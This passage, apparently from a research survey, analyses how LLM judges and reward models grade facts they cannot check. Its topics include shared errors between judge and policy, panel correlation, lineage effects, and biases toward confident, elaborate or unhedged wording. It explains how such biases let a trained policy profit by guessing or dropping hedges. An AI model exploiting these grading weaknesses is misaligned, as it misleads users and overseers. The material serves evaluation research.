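Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge before using it without references. The developer has the judge grade a sample of answers with references and again without them, then counts how many verdicts change. The developer needs references only for the sample, and the comparison shows how often the judge is wrong and whether it is too generous.

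The sample has to include enough of the questions that the judge can't answer. If a developer draws 200 questions at random and the judge knows 90% of them, only 20 are left for estimating its accuracy on those it doesn't know. An estimate of 55% from 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to distinguish a judge that guesses from one with useful partial knowledge. With 200 such questions, the standard error would be 3.5 points. It therefore makes sense to have the judge answer a large pool of questions first, then oversample the ones it gets wrong. The developer can afterwards combine the accuracies on known and unknown questions, weighting them by how often users ask each kind.

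Scalar reward models need a different method because they can't answer the questions. One option is to test the language model that the reward model started from, though later training may have changed how it uses its knowledge. Another is to have the reward model score the true answer and nine plausible false ones of the same type, all worded the same way, such as ten Manchester bands for the Boardwalk question. Random scoring would put the true answer first 10% of the time. A much higher rate across a category of questions would be good evidence that the reward model can identify the true answers in that category, since the identical wording would rule out style as the explanation.

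## Mistakes that the judge and the policy share

A judge that hasn't learned a fact accepts some false answers and rejects others, but a judge that has learned the same error as the policy accepts that error every time. Suppose the policy is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and it answers "The Smiths" when the correct answer is "Oasis". A judge that has learned nothing about the venue might accept or reject this answer, while one that has learned the same error will accept it and reject "Oasis".

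To see how much this matters, suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. Two judges each accept 95% of the right answers. One accepts 20% of the wrong answers. The other shares the policy's false belief on 70% of the questions it got wrong, accepts those answers and rejects the rest:

| | Accepts 20% of wrong answers | Shares 70% of the policy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 665 | 665 |
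| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 210 |
| Share of accepted answers that are false | 8% | 24% |

A benchmark could easily miss this difference. If its false answers come from models whose mistakes the second judge shares only 20% of the time, the two judges get the same score. The second judge's weakness appears only when it grades the policy whose mistakes it shares.

### Why more samples don't help

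Best-of-N sampling helps only if the judge ranks a true response first. In an earlier example, a policy named Oasis in 30% of its samples. Suppose another 30% name The Smiths and the other 40% name various other bands. One judge knows the answer, one scores every response at random, and one ranks The Smiths first, Oasis second and the other bands last. The chance that the user gets Oasis is:

| Samples (N) | Judge knows the answer | Judge scores at random | Judge believes it was The Smiths |
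|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 21% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 30% | 0.3% |

In the last column, the user gets Oasis only if no sample names The Smiths and at least one names Oasis, which has probability 0.7^N − 0.4^N. More samples don't change the result for the judge that guesses, and they make it worse for the judge with the false belief.

Average accuracy over many questions can hide mistakes that the judge and the policy share. If the judge knows the answer to 90% of the questions and shares the policy's error on the other 10%, having it choose from 16 samples instead of 1 raises the share of correct answers from 30% to about 90%, but the policy now gives the shared false answer to nearly all of the remaining questions. Averaging the judge's verdicts over several runs doesn't help, because that only removes errors that vary from run to run.

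### Measuring overlap

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they share no errors. Suppose a policy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a judge, answering the same questions itself, gets 80 right:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 65 | 5 |
| Policy wrong | 15 | 15 |

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 questions (0.3 × 0.2 × 100), so 15 is a lot. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, turns this excess into a number. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model is right or wrong, so the expected agreement is

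$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of questions on which they are both right or both wrong. In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.56 + 0.06, or 0.62, so error consistency is 0.18/0.38, or 0.47.

This measure treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. If the policy says The Smiths and the judge believes it was Happy Mondays, the judge will reject the answer and no harm follows. Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). If the policy and the judge above give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 15 questions they both get wrong, the rate is 80%. With four options per question, two models that picked wrong options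 at random would match a third of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as error consistency, but it uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

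$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If each model puts all its probability on one answer, the example gives an observed agreement of 0.65 + 0.12, or 0.77, and an expected agreement of 0.56 + 0.06/3, or 0.58. CAPA is then 0.19/0.42, or 0.45. Using probabilities helps when two models are nearly undecided. A model that splits 51 to 49 between two options and one that splits 49 to 51 give different answers but hold almost the same view.

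Two models can get the same questions wrong without sharing a false belief, because both may be guessing on the hard ones. Suppose two models answer 50 easy yes-or-no questions correctly and each guess at random on 50 hard ones. Each is 75% accurate and their error consistency is 0.33, although neither believes anything false. When questions have more options, guesses spread across several wrong answers, so matching wrong answers are better evidence of a shared belief.

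### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate (97.5% of pairs on Helm and all of them on Hugging Face). Some pairs are closely related, such as two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Agreement is harder to explain in other pairs, such as Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these.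 Neither company has announced a connection between the models.

The random rate is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options attract 60%, 20% and 20% of mistaken answers, two independent models that are both wrong will match 44% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth. This matters less to a developer than it seems, because a judge drawn to the same wrong answer as the policy will accept it, whatever the reason they agree. The exact rates don't apply to open questions, which have no list of options.

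More accurate models shared more errors. On Helm, the errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models, while coming from the same company added about 2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added 5 points, less than sharing a company (6.6) or a base architecture (7.6). Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

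Errors in the answer keys may contribute to the trend. If a key is wrong, the most accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake. Neither paper estimates the size of this effect.

### From shared errors to inflated grades

Kim and colleagues also took each company's most accurate model on Helm and used its answers as the key for grading the other models. In the example with 100 questions, this method would credit the policy with 77 correct answers, because the judge and the policy both got 65 right and gave the same wrong answer on 12. The policy's true score is 70. If the errors were independent, the judge would accept only about 58 answers and underrate the policy, so the overlap between their errors accounts for all of the inflation.

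On the real data, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones. Overrating is therefore likely when a developer uses the strongest available judge to grade a weaker policy. But this experiment doesn't capture how reading a response may change a judge's initial judgment.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. In the open form, the models wrote out answers, and the judges marked each one correct or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

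Some of that correlation arises because accurate models are both better and more similar to accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and stayed statistically significant for all nine. Smaller judges generally showed a stronger correlation, which is a concern for reward models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

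For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (41%, against 51% for Llama). The judge's marks were well above the multiple-choice scores for both models, which fits the earlier finding that judges tend to accept answers they can't check. But if the judge accepted every right answer, it also accepted about 51% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers (30 of every 59) and 33% of Llama's (16 of every 49). These figures are rough, because the models' accuracy on the open questions could differ from their multiple-choice scores.

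The experiment doesn't prove that shared false beliefs caused the higher marks. Similar models may also write in similar ways, and a judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues say that to establish the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do well.

### Three judges on the same errors

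*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides evidence from much newer models. It compares three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model from TypeSafe that outputs a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. In one test, the judges decided whether a reply from HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies about health, met a particular criterion, and the researchers compared the verdicts with those of physicians.

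Jev gave 92 wrong verdicts on HealthBench. The language models made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. The 27.5% is an estimate based on how often each judge made the same mistake on other replies with the same criterion and correct verdict.

That baseline doesn't adjust for how hard each reply was to judge. If the 92 items were so hard that the other three judges were guessing at random, they would repeat half of Jev's errors, which is close to 55.8%, so the overall figure could reflect shared ignorance. Jev's most confident errors are better evidence of a shared mistake. On 12 of these, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 32 times out of 36, where random guessing would give 18. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12, so disagreement among them can't explain much of this. However, 12 items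 is a small sample, and the three verdicts on each are not independent.

Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the analysis with a second model of the same type, Perplexity's Decider. On its 12 confident HealthBench errors, the language models made the same mistake in only 16 of 36 verdicts. They did so in 13 of the 18 verdicts where the Decider had wrongly accepted a reply as meeting the criterion, but in only 3 of the 18 where it had wrongly rejected one. If that pattern held more widely, adding judges would remove wrong rejections more effectively than wrong acceptances.

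The 55.8% figure doesn't measure how often judges share a false belief about the world, because most of the rubric verdicts behind it don't test factual recall. For example, a judge can usually decide whether a reply tells the user to see a doctor just by reading it. Judges may also make the same error because they all read a criterion literally, or because the human raters followed a convention that the criterion didn't mention.

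Jev disagreed with the human label for factuality on 59.3% of 118 long answers, compared with 17–18% for formality and for the amount of information. Its confidence didn't help identify the errors and was, if anything, higher when it was wrong. But the human labels on this dataset may not measure accuracy very well. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer predicted 68.1% of the labels across the three criteria, about as many as the judges did.

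### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can filter out mistakes that most of its members don't share. *Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed panels of smaller models from different companies. If three judges each accept 20% of false answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only 10.4%, but if all three accept the same 20%, the vote still accepts 20%. In the example at the start of this section, three judges that made the same 210 mistakes as the policy would all accept those 210 false answers.

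Rao and Callison-Burch tested such a panel on nine sets of human judgments. The combined verdict of the three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge's. On HealthBench it was 2.2 points less accurate than Gemini's, although the 95% interval for the difference, from −4.7 to +0.2, includes zero. The panel also repeated 82 of 84 confident errors that Jev made on the other sets with graded ratings.

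The comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because the researchers used the same labels to identify the best judge and to compare it with the panel. A developer without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick. On HealthBench, the panel scored about 77% and its three members scored 70.4%, 76.4% and 79.6%, so the panel did better than a member chosen at random would on average.

Other researchers express overlap as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the effective number is

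$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this idea to nine judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies ten judges on preference data that includes the original RewardBench, and *SynthAVE* (2026) studies 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling products in online shops:

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
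|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

(The correlation of 0.21 follows from the formula.) As $n$ grows, the effective number of judges approaches $1/\bar\rho$. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would provide less evidence than three independent judges.

Some of this correlation must come from questions that are hard for every judge. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and at least one was wrong on 710. If the judges had guessed at random among the three labels on those 710 items, all nine would have been wrong on only about 18. In about half of the unanimous errors, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

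Choosing judges from different companies helps in some cases. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that differences in family, prompt style or training seed didn't account for most shared errors. One of its datasets showed a clear family effect, but even there the ten judges were equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

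A panel can still help when its members make many of the same mistakes. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members, even though its 21 votes were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Some variety in the members' errors can be enough to improve accuracy, especially if the members are about equally accurate. If one member is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it when it is right.

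That may have happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on legal questions. The best model was right on 90.5% of questions, while a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The models were answering questions rather than judging responses, but the test is closer to factual recall than most rubric criteria are. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which the paper cites as evidence that the models collectively know the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

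*JuryProbe* (2026) tests panels of judges on factual claims without giving them references. It corrupts true claims and records which judges fail to notice. In its two main sets of claims, the correlations between judges' misses were 0.40 and 0.37, and the panels agreed on a false claim 3.1 and 18.1 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. This ratio can be high even when such agreement is rare. In a third set it was 54.6, but the panel agreed on a false claim only 0.3% of the time. The errors in all these claims were introduced deliberately, and judges' misses may overlap more on errors that occur naturally.

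Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one judge is wrong and that the answer needs checking.

### Reward models and their own lineage

Reward models can resemble a policy because developers often build both from the same language model. Malik and colleagues tested whether this affects the scores. They took 977 prompts, collected responses from eight language models, and had each reward model rank the responses. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a closely related one, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same preferences.

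The preference is small, and the experiment didn't check whether the responses were true. The preference could reflect a familiar style, shared beliefs or both. Familiar style alone could raise the score of a false statement that the policy phrases in its usual way.

Shared lineage was a clear advantage in training, however. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests of various skills. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models:

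| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on Tulu preferences or both sets | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on Skywork preferences only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy with PPO. A reward model that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark but came from the policy's own lineage raised the policy to 60.2. Relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Lineage isn't the only factor. The reward models trained only on Skywork preferences shared the policy's lineage but learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, and their results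 were in between.

The best-of-16 results make it unlikely that the Llama-based models were simply bad at judging this policy's responses. But PPO changes the policy, so the reward model scores responses that the starting policy would rarely write. A reward model from another lineage may score these responses less accurately, though Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A developer who wants PPO to work has a reason to build the reward model from the policy's lineage, but the findings of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues suggest that related models share more errors. Such a reward model could improve the policy's average score while rewarding false beliefs they share. This is an inference, because Malik and colleagues didn't measure how often each reward model preferred the policy's false statements to true ones, and an average over nine tests can't show it.

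Their experiment may also make the two options look more different than they are. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so they differ only in their later training. Since language models learn most of their facts before that stage, the Llama-based reward models probably had many of the same gaps as the policy. Choosing one of them would lose the gain from PPO without making the judge much more independent. A reward model built on Qwen would differ more, but Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) because mixing tokenizers is complicated.

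Goel and colleagues found some support for choosing an unrelated supervisor when they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong model improved more when the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the weaker model had. The strong model trained on weak labels was right on 42.2% of the items that the weak model got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. These experiments used fixed labels for classification, not PPO, so they don't contradict the results of Malik and colleagues. A supervisor may need both to know different things from the policy and to score its new responses sensibly.

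With an answer key, researchers could test the tension directly. They could collect a policy's natural errors, pair each with the true answer in the same wording, and compare reward models from the policy's lineage with reward models built on a different base. They could then repeat the test on the same questions, using false answers from an unrelated model. If the reward models from the policy's lineage did worse than the others only on the policy's own errors, neither question difficulty nor a general lack of knowledge could explain the gap.

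## What reward models score when they cannot check a fact

A reward model has to produce a score even when it hasn't learned the fact that a response states, so the score then depends on other features, such as confident wording, length, formatting, specific detail and plausibility. Training gives these features weight because they correlated with truth, or at least with the labeller's approval, in the preference pairs. People who check their facts may well write more clearly, so clear writing is a reasonable clue to accuracy in general, but it can't establish a particular fact, such as which band played at a given venue.

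Even a small weight can decide the result. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to an answer that it recognises as true and subtracts 0.5 for hedging. It compares "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not certain" with a plain statement that it was The Smiths:

| | Score of Oasis minus score of The Smiths | Probability of preferring Oasis |
|---|---|---|
| Model has learned the fact | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
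| Model hasn't learned the fact | −0.5 | 38% |

Testing a reward model on facts it has learned would barely reveal its bias against hedging. Researchers can measure such a bias more directly by changing one feature of a response without changing its correctness.

### Confident and hedged wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports an early test, in which a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, scored replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" The replies used common openings such as "I think it's". Plainly worded replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

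Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between the scores for plain and hedged wording corresponds to a 99.7% preference for plain wording. The people who labelled the model's training data chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. A preference of 55 to 45 would correspond to a gap of about 0.2. Training seems to have greatly amplified the labellers' slight preference, although the replies were so unlike ordinary responses that the exact scores may not mean much.

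In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from the original RewardBench and made versions that differed only in an added line, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". The reward models they tested consistently preferred the high-confidence version, whether the benchmark labels the response as better or worse.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the OpenAssistant model alongside four recent ones, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about common sense, maths and general knowledge. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, though a user would want the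 opposite.

Missing knowledge isn't the only cause. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judges graded answers with a reference answer in front of them, so they had no need to know the fact. A hedge still changed many verdicts. These are two judges' results on 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers from GPT-4:

| Judge | Wording | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected |
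|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 95.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 94.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Hedged | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The smaller judge rejected hedged answers much more often than unhedged ones, whether they were correct or incorrect. Its balanced accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.9% to 67.5%, so it could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers about as well as before. It may have treated openings like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a failure to answer. A reference answer therefore doesn't remove this bias from a weak judge, although the larger judge mostly compared the answer with the reference.

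Some of the bias probably comes from human labellers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the outputs more carefully themselves. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. This was partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

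In the same study, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of overall quality. Zhou and colleagues found a human dislike of hedging in their training data, but no preference for confident wording over plain wording. The two studies used different texts and measures, so it remains unclear whether a policy gains by sounding sure or only loses by sounding unsure. Either way, "It was The Smiths" would probably score higher than "I think it was The Smiths".

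### Length and formatting

The next table adds newer reward models to the 2024 RM-Bench results from Liu and colleagues, grouped by which response was more elaborate in style. The newer figures come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and, for the Llama version, from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reproduces the developers' results. Guessing gives 50%:

| Reward model | True response more elaborate | Same style | False response more elaborate |
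|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The last column has improved greatly, but newer models can still favor more elaborate responses. Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns an accuracy $a$ into a difference in score, ln(a/(1 − a)). The average of the differences for the two outer columns estimates how much being correct adds to a response's score, and half the gap between them estimates how much being more elaborate adds. Being correct adds an estimated 0.98 for the 2024 Skywork model and 2.67 for the 2025 Llama version, while being more elaborate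 adds 1.11 and 0.81, respectively.

The advantage of being correct almost tripled, while the advantage of elaborate style fell by only about a quarter, so most of the improvement came from better detection of errors. When the newer model hasn't learned a fact, style could still matter nearly as much as before. This calculation is rough because it treats all prompts as equally hard and the results also cover maths, code and safety. If the newer model benefited from overlap with public benchmarks, as Land and Bikel's audit suggested it might have, the figure of 2.67 is too high.

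A recently trained reward model can still be inaccurate if it learned from old preferences. *Patterning in Practice* reports results for a model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on an older set of Skywork preferences, which served as a baseline for the paper's own method. The model was right only 42.4% of the time when the false response was more elaborate.

Developers can also overcorrect. SOLAR did better when the false response was more elaborate, so it seems to have preferred short, plain text. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal among current reward models. For each of a set of school maths problems, they compared a correct solution, an incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words on average). The old OpenAssistant model barely distinguished the correct solution from the incorrect one at normal length,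 but usually preferred the correct one once it was padded. Several newer models did the opposite, more often ranking the short incorrect solution above the long correct one.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. On RM-Bench, however, the new Skywork models still gain from elaborate style. The results probably differ because RM-Bench's detailed responses contain more information and formatting, while the padded maths solutions contain only more words. A reward model can penalise padding and still give too much credit for detail. RM-Bench doesn't vary length and detail separately, so it can't show how much each contributes.

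Scoring correctness separately from length doesn't give a reward model any new way to check an answer. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives each response one score for correctness and another for verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted the scores, the correctness score clearly separated right responses from wrong ones only on safety prompts, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

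### Plausibility and implausible details

Plausibility is more closely related to truth than tone or length is, and some judges are explicitly told to use it. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model study 100 sample cases from each part of a benchmark and write reusable grading instructions for that part. Its instructions for the Factuality questions in RewardBench 2 include the rule "Treat implausible or unsupported specifics as hallucinations," with the example of a claim that a software update added a 10x zoom to the iPhone 6s Plus. The instructions also include a warning against rewarding elaborate detail or a confident tone that masks errors.

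Instructions of this kind raised Qwen3-8B's Factuality score from 52.2% to 64.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 69.1% to 84.4%, on questions outside the sample. Since the instructions don't supply the missing facts, the judges must have made better use of what they had already learned or of clues in the text. The researchers didn't test the plausibility rule alone, so its contribution is unknown. The instructions also put accuracy ahead of other qualities, which probably helped a lot, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did poorly when asked for the best response instead of the most accurate one.

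RewardBench 2 is also a favourable place to use such a rule. Many of its mistakes are deliberate, and three of the four responses to each question are false. Both conditions matter, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid \text{implausible})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{implausible})} = \frac{P(\text{implausible} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{implausible} \mid \text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

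Implausibility is evidence of falsehood only if false answers seem implausible more often than true ones do. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 true and 100 false answers:

| | Deliberate mistakes, ordinary facts | Natural errors, surprising facts |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that seem implausible | 40 | 10 |
| True answers that seem implausible | 5 | 20 |
| Share of implausible answers that are false | 89% | 33% |

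In the right-hand column, a judge that rejects whatever seems implausible rejects two true answers for every false one. This can easily happen with trivia, because people like to ask questions with unexpected answers, and with natural errors, because a language model tends to produce what sounds likely. For example, a 1939 cricket Test between South Africa and England ended in a draw because England had to catch their boat home. A judge that hasn't learned this might well think it was made up and prefer a false answer that gives rain as the reason.

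The word "unsupported" in the rule is also a problem because a judge without documents can only compare a detail with what it has learned, so any obscure truth may look unsupported. Judges are usually generous towards answers they can't check, but a judge that applied the rule strictly would be suspicious of all of them. A policy could then score better by leaving out correct dates and names. Plausibility works best as a reason to look something up, or to choose between two answers when nothing better is available. It is a weak reason to reject a single answer in a field where surprising facts are common.

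### How to score "I don't know"

A policy that lacks a fact can abstain instead of guessing, but most benchmarks discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

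They recommend telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and scoring it accordingly. With a threshold of $t$, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score of an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, the rule behind the AA-Omniscience Index. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and a threshold of 0 brings back ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

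Under this rule, the grader can score "I don't know" without information about what the policy has learned. With a threshold of 0.75, both the plain and the hedged Oasis answers score 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and "The Smiths" scores −3. If the policy is 90% confident in Oasis, answering has an expected score of 0.6, so it should answer. If it is 30% confident, the expected score is −1.8, so it should abstain.

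The rule gives no extra credit for a suitable hedge. Fein and colleagues propose a ranking that does, for reward models that can judge the question. A plain right answer comes first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. "I don't know" would fit between the right answers and the wrong ones.

Reward models trained on preferences don't follow any such rule, but their scores imply a threshold of their own. If right answers to a question score $r_R$ on average, wrong ones $r_W$ and "I don't know" $r_A$, answering pays when the policy's confidence is above

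$$\frac{r_A - r_W}{r_R - r_W}$$

With the earlier scores of 2.0 for Oasis and 0.5 for The Smiths, "I don't know" would need a score of 1.625 to set the threshold for guessing at 0.75. If it scored below 0.5, the policy should always guess. Human preferences push the score for "I don't know" down. Hosking and colleagues examined how ten faults affected people's overall ratings and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

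### How a generous judge makes guessing pay

The rule from Kalai and colleagues assumes that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. They note that several of the benchmarks they reviewed use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a wrong guess. If the judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of right answers and a share $\beta$ of wrong ones, an answer with confidence $p$ has an acceptance rate of

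$$A = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

The policy's expected reward is then $(A-t)/(1-t)$, so it gains by answering whenever the acceptance rate $A$ is above the threshold $t$, regardless of how likely the answer is to be true.

Suppose a policy is 30% confident in its answers, the threshold is 0.75, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. (The earlier estimate for GPT-4o on questions it had answered incorrectly was also 70%.) The judge would accept 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70, or 77.5%, of the policy's guesses. Guessing would earn an average reward of +0.1 and abstaining would earn 0, so training on these rewards would teach the policy to guess, even though a guess would average −1.8 if scored against the true answers.

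Solving for $p$ gives the confidence above which answering pays:

$$p^* = \frac{t-\beta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

For this judge it is 0.20, not the intended 0.75. A larger penalty for rejected answers can correct it. Raising the penalty from 3 to 7.9 moves the point back to 0.75, but only for questions on which the judge is equally generous. The table shows what the two penalties do when the judge accepts 95% of right answers:

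| Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays above (penalty 3) | Answering pays above (penalty 7.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 93% |
| 30% | 69% | 90% |
| 50% | 56% | 86% |
| 70% | 20% | 75% |

A judge with good knowledge of geography but little of local music would need a larger penalty for music questions than for geography questions. Using the larger penalty for both would teach the policy to decline geography questions that it has a 90% chance of answering correctly, while using the smaller one for both would teach it to guess about bands.

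A judge that rejects too many right answers causes the opposite problem. Given a reference answer, Llama 3 8B accepted only 47.8% of correct answers that contained a hedge. Under a threshold of 0.75, a policy that always answered correctly but always hedged would receive an average reward of about −1.1 from that judge, less than it would get for saying "I don't know" to everything. The same policy would score well if it dropped the hedges, so a rule meant to encourage honesty about uncertainty would train the policy to stop expressing uncertainty.

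A scalar reward model that hasn't learned a fact gives nearly equal scores to right and wrong answers phrased the same way, so its scores no longer imply a useful confidence threshold for answering. If "I don't know" scores lower than both, the policy should always guess, and if it scores higher than both, the policy should always abstain, however confident it is.

### Judges that report their own uncertainty

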